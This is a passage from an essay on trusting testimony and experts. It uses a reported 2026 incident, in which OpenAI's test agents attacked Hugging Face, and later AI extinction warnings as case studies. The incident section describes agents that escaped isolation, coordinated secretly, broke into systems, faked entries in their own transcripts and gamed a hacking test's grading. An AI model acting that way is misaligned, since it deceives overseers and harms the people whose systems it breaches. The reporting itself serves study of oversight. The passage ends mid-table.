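In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén extends the earlier example of a second medical opinion to whole fields of experts. About 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is partly causing global warming. Suppose that a few powerful scientists had first proposed this, and that the others had accepted it purely on their word. The others' agreement would then give the public no further reason to believe it, because they would have agreed even if the first few had been wrong. In reality, climate scientists mostly assess the theory for themselves, often using different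 evidence, so it would be very surprising if nearly all of them agreed on something false.

Independent judgment can make a majority much more accurate, even in a small group. Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least six are right is about 75.3%. If ten of them copy the eleventh, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

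Now suppose that one of the eleven is better than the rest and is right 70% of the time. Each of the other ten would be more accurate if they copied her, and would have no selfish reason not to. But if they all copied her, the majority would be right 70% of the time, compared with about 77.4% if they all judged for themselves. Judging independently therefore makes each of the ten less accurate by ten points, but it benefits everyone who relies on the majority, which becomes more accurate by over seven points.

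The ten don't have to stay less accurate either. Each of the eleven can adopt the majority's answer and be right 77.4% of the time, as long as they all write down their own verdicts before learning what the others think.

One judge who copies does little harm. If ten judges who are each right 60% of the time think independently and an eleventh copies one of them, the majority is right about 73.3% of the time, two percentage points less than with eleven independent judges of the same accuracy. Among thousands of climate scientists, one copier's effect would be too small to notice. An expert's duty to think for herself is therefore rather like a duty to vote, since it matters a great deal that most people do it but one person's failure to do it makes very little difference.

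Dellsén limits his conclusion to people whom others consult as experts. His essay ends, "Believe me, I'm an expert – or don't, if you are one." He thinks laypeople should defer to experts on climate change, and that an expert consensus would be pointless if they didn't.

Eleanor isn't an expert on the ethics of meat, but other people may still ask what she thinks. Even if she hasn't worked out the answer herself, she can avoid misleading them by saying where she got her view, as the passengers who heard about the carpenter's warning can.

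### Working it out while believing the answer

Matheson distinguishes people who merely defer, accepting an answer and stopping there, from those who defer and then try to see for themselves why the answer is right. His example is Dana, a logic student whose professor has told her that "not both A and B" means the same as "either not A or not B". She believes him, thinks about it one night, and suddenly sees why it must be so. Levy recommended much the same approach to laypeople who read about science.

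Matheson doesn't conclude that people should do this for every question. In a later book, *Why It's OK Not to Think for Yourself* (2023), he argues that it is often best to take other people's word.

Hills doubts that this works easily for moral questions. Suppose your family taught you that abortion was always wrong, and you now want to judge the question by your own understanding. She thinks you typically have to suspend the belief and treat the question as open again, because judging it by your own understanding is difficult, though perhaps not impossible, while you already have an answer. That may be good advice for someone whose upbringing has left her unable to imagine another answer. But Dana didn't have to doubt her professor before she could see why he was right, and Hills gives no evidence that this is harder to do with moral questions.

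Suspending belief can also be unfair to the speaker. If your partner tells you that he has fed the dogs and you won't believe him until you have seen the bowls, Matheson says, you show distrust he doesn't deserve. It is much worse to respond this way to a colleague who reports that someone at work has harassed her, especially if you doubt her out of prejudice. It is different if you already believe her and ask for her reasons because you want to understand. Matheson adds that you don't wrong a doctor by getting a second opinion before a serious operation, since the stakes justify seeking more evidence than you need to believe the doctor.

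If Eleanor defers to her friend but still examines the question herself, most of the conflict between accuracy and understanding therefore disappears. To see how much remains, suppose that Eleanor answers 60% of moral questions correctly and her friend 90%, that they judge independently, and that each question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose also that whenever Eleanor reaches the right answer herself, she sees the right reasons for it. She could follow one of three policies over 100 decisions.

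| Eleanor's policy | Right decisions | Right decisions whose reasons she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her own judgment | 60 | 60 |
| Take her friend's word and think no more about it | 90 | 0 |
| Work out her own answer, then do as her friend says | 90 | 54 |

If a right decision is worth 1 and seeing the reasons for it adds *w*, Eleanor does better to follow her own judgment than to take her friend's word without thinking if *w* is more than 0.5. Someone who agrees with Hills about moral worth might well accept a value that high. But for following her own judgment to be better than working out an answer and then doing as her friend says, *w* must be more than 5, and few people could believe that seeing why an action is right matters more than five times as much as doing it.

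Hills might object that Eleanor would have acted the same way in those 54 cases without seeing the reasons, so she isn't acting on them. But a person can have two reasons for an action, each enough on its own. A woman who returns a lost wallet because its owner will need it has acted well, even if she would have returned it anyway because the law required it.

In 36 decisions, Eleanor's friend is right and Eleanor is wrong, so Eleanor does the right thing against her own judgment. That is easy enough if it means giving up bacon, since little harm is done if her friend is mistaken. It is much harder for someone whose priest says she may help a friend to die. If she has thought about it as carefully as she can and it still seems to her to be killing, she may believe the priest is probably right and still be unable to do it.

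## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: believing companies about their own AI

A company that describes its own AI gains or loses by what people believe, unlike Eleanor's friend, who had nothing to gain if Eleanor gave up meat. The company also often knows things nobody else can check. In the summer of 2026, the public had to decide how far to believe OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about an attack its own AI had carried out.

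AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that work through a task by running commands and using other software. OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, on computers that it meant to keep cut off from the internet.

### Who said what, and when

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face said that AI agents had broken into part of its systems, that it had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions, and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used.

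The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI described what happened next in a technical report of 26 August. On 19 July a monitoring tool picked up odd activity on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had also found the storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to cancel the credentials.

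OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July and added seven points to it on 28 July. Also on 28 July, Hugging Face released a technical timeline that Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called extremely detailed. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a joint report. For the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. The report appears on both organisations' websites, but it describes a single investigation by three people.

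Some of what OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July looks different in the light of later accounts.

| OpenAI on 21 July | Later account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The test ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents in other OpenAI research had reached the internet through the same kind of software service by 26 May | OpenAI, 26 August |
| "An even more capable pre-release model" took part | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | OpenAI, 28 July |
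| Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | The team noticed activity on OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face's records tied it to the attack | OpenAI, 26 August |
| The agents broke in to get the test's solutions | They seem mainly to have been looking for how the test marked answers | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changes like these don't show that public reporting failed, and that the real failure would be changing the claims silently. OpenAI dated its updates. The erroneous descriptions "highly isolated" and "discovered internally" made the company look better than the later accounts do, but "pre-release" made it look worse.

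### When the expert gains by what you believe

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls situations like this strategic expertise contexts. One party knows much less than the other because the other is an expert, and both are aware of the gap. Their interests don't fully coincide, which gives the ignorant party at least some reason not to trust the expert completely, even if the expert isn't lying. His examples include patients and doctors, and customers and manufacturers. The physicists in Hardwig's example also took one another's word, but a wrong result would have hurt them all.

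Guerrero thinks philosophers have based their views about testimony on unrepresentative cases. The man who directed the traveller to her hotel was no expert and had nothing to gain, so it is easy to say she could believe him unless she had a reason not to. In a strategic context, the hearer has such a reason from the start. Guerrero compares testimony there to eyesight in a hall of mirrors and concludes that nobody is justified by default in believing it.

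He also denies that a hearer can get knowledge this way without doing some checking. He argues that if you know something, you could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. But someone who believes an honest manufacturer would have believed a dishonest one just as readily, because she can't tell them apart. This conclusion is less secure. Guerrero admits that on some versions of the requirement, a hearer who happens to be dealing with a good expert may have knowledge. Having an interest in the outcome also doesn't show how often someone says false things. A mechanic wants your money, but if he depends on regular customers, he may rarely mislead them.

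An anti-reductionist can reply that the expert's interest is a defeater, so the right to believe people by default never covered such cases. Guerrero allows that this right may survive in this limited form. On either view, someone reading OpenAI's account needs grounds for believing it.

Guerrero separates four things a layperson may need to know: whether a speaker is an expert, whether she is more expert than a rival, whether she believes what she says, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. OpenAI is clearly an expert on its own models, since nobody knows more about them. But its expertise makes its sincerity and accuracy harder to judge, because few outsiders could recognise a false statement.

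### What each belief rests on

Someone who says "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the problem is now under control" is relying on several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

The claim that there was an attack rests on Hugging Face's word. Hugging Face had the log, and it had little reason to invent a break-in that embarrassed it. It also said that it couldn't identify the model, so, like Clifford's explorer and unlike his whaler, it kept to what it was in a position to know.

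The claim that OpenAI's agents were responsible rests on a match between OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's. The match is strong evidence because the companies gathered their records separately and OpenAI would have preferred not to find one. Their published accounts are less independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face may also have found it less embarrassing to be breached by an unprecedented AI than by an ordinary hacker. But it was the party best placed to contradict OpenAI, and the harm it had suffered gave it a reason to.

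Most of what is known about the agents' actions comes from the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

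Other claims rest on OpenAI's word alone, or nearly so:

- The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.
- OpenAI never meant the research prototype for release. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether it could have influenced products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.
- The agents' earlier and later misconduct, including a break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.
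- OpenAI's repairs will prevent another attack.

OpenAI says that it engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its lawyers, and that CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings. A reader of OpenAI's report therefore has OpenAI's word that CrowdStrike agreed, which is weaker evidence than a statement from CrowdStrike.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for data.

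OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start date as 7 July. The investigators' own text corrects this, though almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how much damage the agents did or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted a full inquiry to trace the causes and judge the repairs, and thought this could take weeks or months.

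The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and the text they generated while working. By the second visit they had about 285. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

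This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably six more to the right agent. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, the chance of tracing 99 or more would have been about 4%. On the third visit, with the fuller set, they also learned for the first time that agents had succeeded in faking some entries in their own transcripts.

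The check is limited because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could not reveal anything missing from both. Hugging Face's records provided a small outside test. They date the end of the agents' access to 13 July, as the transcripts do.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time they had, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. They report that it made mistakes and tended to summarise events from the attacking agent's point of view. In one case an agent had attached a harmless-looking label to malicious code, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them deliberately. The investigators might have made fewer errors by reading a small sample themselves, but they would have missed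 most of the events.

OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, although the investigators' private report had contained over 100. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers can't see what was removed and have to take the investigators' word for it.

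The investigators have interests too, and they disclose them. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive" terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The investigators did lack these, but the terms still allowed them to discover that their data was incomplete, contradict OpenAI's first account of the agents' aims, and publish both findings.

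### A company's verdict on its own safeguards

Companies also test their own models and publish their conclusions about how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work. In its August report, OpenAI claimed that the safeguards in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe. It had switched off or reduced many of these safeguards for the test, to measure what the models could do at full strength.

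The claim matters commercially because customers use the products, not the research prototype. OpenAI has the expertise to make it and may well believe it. Wijk and colleagues think one kind of safeguard, the filters that block hacking, would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this because it was outside the questions they had agreed to examine. Detecting an attack also doesn't always stop it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the agents' suspicious activity, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

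A company can also publish a wrong score in good faith. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a code as proof. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in, and OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted them.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 35 of them impossible, and a model can solve 30 of the others without cheating. If it also submits generated codes for the impossible tasks, it scores 65. The company would then report more than twice the true score without anyone having lied. This kind of cheating would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking ability, and safer than it is on a test of good behaviour.

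### Admissions and delays

Some of what OpenAI published was embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the company's account of signs it had missed or failed to act on. After investigating the alert of 27 June, OpenAI let the test continue, and on 5 July it found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day.

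An admission like this deserves more belief than a reassurance, because a company would hardly ever make a false one. Suppose OpenAI would say "no customer data was affected" in 99% of cases where that was true and 30% of cases where it was false. Suppose also that it would admit to a mishandled alert in 40% of cases where there had been one and 1% of cases where there hadn't. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance beforehand should then be about 77% confident in the reassurance and about 98% confident in the admission.

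A company loses little by admitting something that is about to come out anyway. By 21 July Hugging Face had OpenAI's server address in its records and had informed law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept its part in the attack secret for long. But it could probably have kept quiet about the alert of 27 June.

What the speaker stands to gain also matters. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", said that it involved state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. OpenAI sells such models, so its account of how powerful they are is partly an advertisement. Readers therefore have less reason to take its word on the agents' skill than on the company's own mistakes.

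The admissions were also late. On 13 May an agent in a training run used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI described the message boards publicly on 5 August, ten weeks later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days after it ended. OpenAI says that in early July the importance of the agents' communication wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. That may be true, and investigations take time.

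When a company is slow to disclose incidents, its silence is weaker evidence that nothing has happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious incident in some period, and the company would reveal only 20% of such incidents within two months. If two months pass without news, the chance that there was an incident falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

### What would make the trust well placed

Guerrero finds that most of the usual signs of a good expert are weak here. Hearers learn nothing from a disclosed interest if they already know that a company wants to sell its product, and credentials don't show that an expert is being frank. A track record is more useful if laypeople can interpret it. He distinguishes a record of being right from a record of integrity, such as not cherry-picking data or repeating refuted claims.

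Outside evaluators help most when they can choose what to look at. Given the 30% figure, investigators who had written a final report from the first selection would have misled their readers without meaning to. With a right of access, they also wouldn't have to worry that a critical report might stop the next invitation. Companies have some legitimate secrets, but an investigator can see a document without publishing it.

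Auditors raise the same problem if the company chooses and pays them. Guerrero notes that professions are bad at disciplining their own members, and that industries have set up bodies to give credentials to experts who support them. He suggests drawing expert witnesses at random from a register, so that nobody can pick them for the answers they will give. Regulators could choose auditors for AI companies the same way, though few people have the skills to do the audits, and many of those who do have worked for the companies or hope to.

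Penalties change what a company has reason to say. Guerrero tells of Chinese airline officials in charge of preparing computers for the year 2000 who were on one of the airline's planes in the air as the year began, which gave them a strong reason to make sure the computers worked. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against breaking into computers. But a penalty for the attack would give a company a reason to hide the next one. If the aim is to make companies' statements believable, the heaviest penalties should be for concealment and false statements, with lighter penalties for companies that report promptly.

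The fine needed to deter a company from hiding an incident also depends on how much access investigators have. If hiding the incident would save the company $50 million and there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out, the fine has to exceed $500 million to make disclosure cheaper. If real access for investigators raises that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $100 million is enough.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's promises more easily than others. On 29 July it said that METR and Redwood would publish their terms, scope and findings, and they did. In August it promised stronger containment, closer monitoring of agents, better training and a more centralised response to incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not assess these plans, and members of the public can't see whether OpenAI has carried them out. But they can follow later incidents and compare them with July's, when OpenAI took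 seven days after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, and needed the victim's records to be sure.

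## "AI could kill us all": what the warnings of September 2026 ask of a listener

Someone with access to the right records could check most of what OpenAI said about the Hugging Face attack, but no record can confirm a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity. Nobody could confirm it afterwards either, because there would be no survivors. In September 2026, people who had helped to build AI made such forecasts to an enormous audience.

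On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound moderate in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

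According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also said that many staff at OpenAI carried on because they hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic did understand the risks, but carried on because they thought that if they didn't get there first, someone less careful would. He called this a "hubristic gamble".

The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight*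 asked Geoffrey Hinton about that figure. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, said the estimate was "not unreasonable".

Coxon had reported what his colleagues believed, Hubinger had given a probability, and Hinton had declined to call that probability unreasonable, which is less than giving the same number himself. Even so, this must have sounded to many viewers like three experts agreeing.

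### What the polls found

American polls soon recorded considerable alarm. Politico surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, and according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed but not stopped. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

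In a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October, 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of AI causing human extinction (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The figure was 40% among Democrats and 24% among Republicans. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%).

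None of these answers is a probability. You can be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, and one person's "high risk" may be another's "moderate". The polls also can't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, thinks Coxon's "tall tales" set something loose in the American psyche. But Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly changed since March.

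The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. These attitudes are consistent. Those respondents may trust the people who resign more than the people who stay, or find a company's admissions more believable than its reassurances. Their fear may also have come from somewhere else. A reporter in Fortune (2026) suggests that it came from the Hugging Face attack, which had given people a tangible example of AI going wrong, and from Coxon's "authoritative confidence".

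### Is anyone an authority on this probability?

On Jäger's definition, someone is your authority only if they are in a substantially better position than you to find the truth about the question at hand. Coxon and Hubinger are far better placed than most people to say how their companies train models and what their colleagues fear, but it doesn't follow that they are better placed to say how likely extinction is.

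Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write a newsletter together, deny that anyone is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay of 2024, they say that there are basically three ways to justify a probability to somebody who doubts it:

- *Past cases*: an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as cases similar to AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these reveal nothing about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
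- *Theory*: astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
- *Judgment*: a forecaster may be unable to explain her estimate but ask people to trust it because her earlier forecasts were good.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the appeal to a good record fails too. If someone who had called every election correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't believe her, because her skill with elections is no evidence that she knows about aliens. You also can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event a chance below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, she is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but the event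 almost never happens and her score barely changes. They calculate that it would take many millions of forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. They conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's".

If they are right, no authority supports the figure of 10%. That wouldn't make 10% too high, because a lower figure would also need past cases or a theory to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this. In their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe the outcome they regard as the median and say that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. Narayanan also told Persuasion (2026) that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously. He and Kapoor still suspect that the published estimates run high, because people who think AI will transform the world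 are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. But selection can also lower the estimates, since someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has a good reason not to take a job building it, or to leave one, as Coxon did.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes up another of Marcus's doubts, that most of the insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields it would involve. If they imagine an engineered virus, for example, their estimate depends on virology as well as computing. This doesn't necessarily discredit the estimate, because none of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could have done the whole experiment either. But somebody had done the work on each part of that experiment. It isn't clear that anybody has done the equivalent work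 on each part of an extinction estimate, or who would combine the parts.

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, was dismayed that so few people asked where the claims came from. He thinks the public assumed that whoever makes the technology must know best. He argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, so its staff get a respectful hearing whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, while critics end up in what the linguist Emily Bender calls the "sceptics box".

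Ball is right that building something is a weak qualification for predicting what it will do to the world. The engineers who built the first cars understood the brakes, but they had no special insight into how many people would die on the roads sixty years later. Ball doesn't name anyone better placed to estimate the chance of extinction, nor is he trying to. He thinks the argument should be about framing, not numbers, and he worries, as others do, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The ABC poll gives some reason to doubt that it has distracted the public, because after a month of such talk respondents were still about twice as likely to see a high risk to jobs as a high risk of extinction.

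### Is it a sales pitch?

Others dismissed the warnings as a commercial trick. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes three versions of this charge. The companies may be advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to be useful to a business. They may want to distract from plagiarism and water use. Or they may hope for rules that allow only a few well-connected firms to build AI.

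Alexander thinks that all three are clearly false. He argues that the leaders who now give these warnings gave them before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in tech. He also argues that the plot would be stupid. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* supports this second argument, pointing out that politicians used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses just as both companies needed to grow and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

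His other argument is that people outside the companies are worried too. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. They answered in 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is good evidence that the warnings aren't a marketing plot, because most of these people gain nothing when Anthropic or OpenAI sells more. It is weaker evidence about how likely such an outcome is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that combining forecasts doesn't help much if the forecasters share the same biases. They also mention a criticism of the series this survey belongs to, that the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

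Someone who warns about AI can have a motive that their employer lacks. Big Technology observes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate the warning. Coxon also probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by resigning, according to Alexander, and the blogger Zvi reported in November, in *AI #195*, that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

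All this evidence concerns honesty, the first of Clifford's three requirements. It makes it very hard to doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. But it does not show that they could know whether it is true, just as the old whaler's honesty did not show that he could know about the ice at the Pole.

The surveys and forecasts also differ in subject. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another.

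| Whose estimate | Of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI wiping out humanity within the next decade | More than 10% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Over half said at least 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 3%, with the middle half between 0.25% and 12% |
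| Skilled forecasters in the same tournament | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, with three-quarters at 1% or less |

"Disempowerment" could include a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them, so the survey didn't show that "half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance we all die," as a listener might be told.

### What the theories ask of a listener

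Suppose a woman watched Hinton on *Newsnight*. She hadn't thought much about the subject, but if asked that morning, she would have put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next ten years at 0.1%.

A local reductionist such as Fricker would ask what grounds she has for thinking Hubinger reliable on this question. She has good grounds for thinking him sincere, but none for thinking him accurate, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. She shouldn't take the 10% on his word. She can still believe much of what Coxon said. He worked at both companies, and a senior colleague publicly confirmed his account, so she has grounds for thinking that some people building AI are afraid of it. Marcus makes the same distinction. Talking Points Memo quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a plausible first-hand picture of the thinking inside the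 companies.

An anti-reductionist would let her believe what she hears until she has a reason not to. She will have one as soon as she learns that other well-qualified people disagree, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and says he isn't worried. On this view she may believe that AI *could* kill us all, but if that means only that it is possible, she already believed it when she put the probability at 0.1%. She may also believe that Hubinger's own credence is above 10%. But anti-reductionism is a theory of when to accept statements as true, not of when to adopt somebody else's degree of confidence, so it gives her little guidance on whether to share that credence.

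If Hubinger is her authority, preemption requires her to set aside her own reasons and move to 10% or higher. If he isn't, the view gives her no guidance on what to believe. On Zagzebski's test, he is her authority if she conscientiously judges that she would do better by adopting his belief than by relying on herself, and two equally careful viewers could reach opposite conclusions about that. Grundmann's requirements are stricter. An expert has authority on a question only if the expert's belief about it is well founded, and disagreement among experts is a good reason to withhold deference. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody meets his requirements, and preemptionists can't help her.

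The argument from self-trust is more awkward for her. She may take comfort in the claim that no forecaster's hunch is more credible than hers, but hers is no more credible either, since her 0.1% didn't come from past cases or a theory any more than theirs did. Foley would say that since she trusts her own untested opinion to some extent, she should give some trust to other people's, and Zagzebski would agree, especially if they have been careful. So she can't stay at 0.1% just because the figure is hers. But by the same reasoning she should also trust LeCun and the forecasters in the tournament, and neither Foley nor Zagzebski explains how to combine trust in people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

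Clifford would tell the listener not to believe the 10% figure, because she has no reasonable grounds for thinking that Hubinger was in a position to know it. He would also tell her not to believe that AI is safe. He thought people must often act on probabilities when they can't justify a belief, but he meant probabilities based on experience, and he doesn't say what to do when experience provides none.

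Huemer's argument against thinking for oneself doesn't apply here, because it depends on experts being more accurate. If nobody is, the listener loses no accuracy by judging the question herself, though she has no reason to expect to judge it well. She can gain understanding by finding out what the estimate depends on, such as whether companies will build systems more capable than people, whether such systems would pursue aims nobody intended, and whether anyone could stop them. Other people do know more than she does about some of these questions. For example, the investigators who read the Hugging Face transcripts can tell her how agents behaved when they got out of a test. She would then be deciding whom to trust about what, which is what Nguyen meant by meta-autonomy. This is more useful than looking for one person to trust about everything.

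The listener's autonomy as a citizen is also at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it. On that view, the listener may ask a government for its reasons and need not accept "experts say 10%" as one of them.

### From 0.1% to what?

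The total evidence view tells her to weigh Hubinger's estimate together with whatever supported her own. There are several ways to do this. The simplest is to average the two probabilities:

(0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%.

Another is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so hers are 1 to 999 and his are 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

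√(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 1/95,

which is a probability of about 1.0%. Both methods give the two opinions equal weight, and one result is nearly five times the other.

If she thinks one of the two figures is right and is equally likely to be his or hers, 5.05% is the correct answer. If she thinks both are probably wrong by some large factor, his too high and hers too low, averaging the log-odds is more natural, because on that scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about the same size as the step from 1% to 10%.

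The two ways of averaging also have opposite faults. Suppose she had started at one in a billion. Averaging the probabilities would still give 5%, so being a million times more sceptical would have made almost no difference. Averaging the log-odds would give about one in 95,000, so one very sceptical person could cancel almost any warning by naming a small enough number.

She could instead treat the warning as evidence and ask how much more likely she would be to hear it if AI were going to kill everyone than if it weren't. The reliable speaker in the opening section was nine times as likely to say "yes" when the claim was true as when it was false. The table shows how strong the warning would have to be as evidence to justify each result.

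| What she does | Her new credence | How many times likelier the warning must be if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
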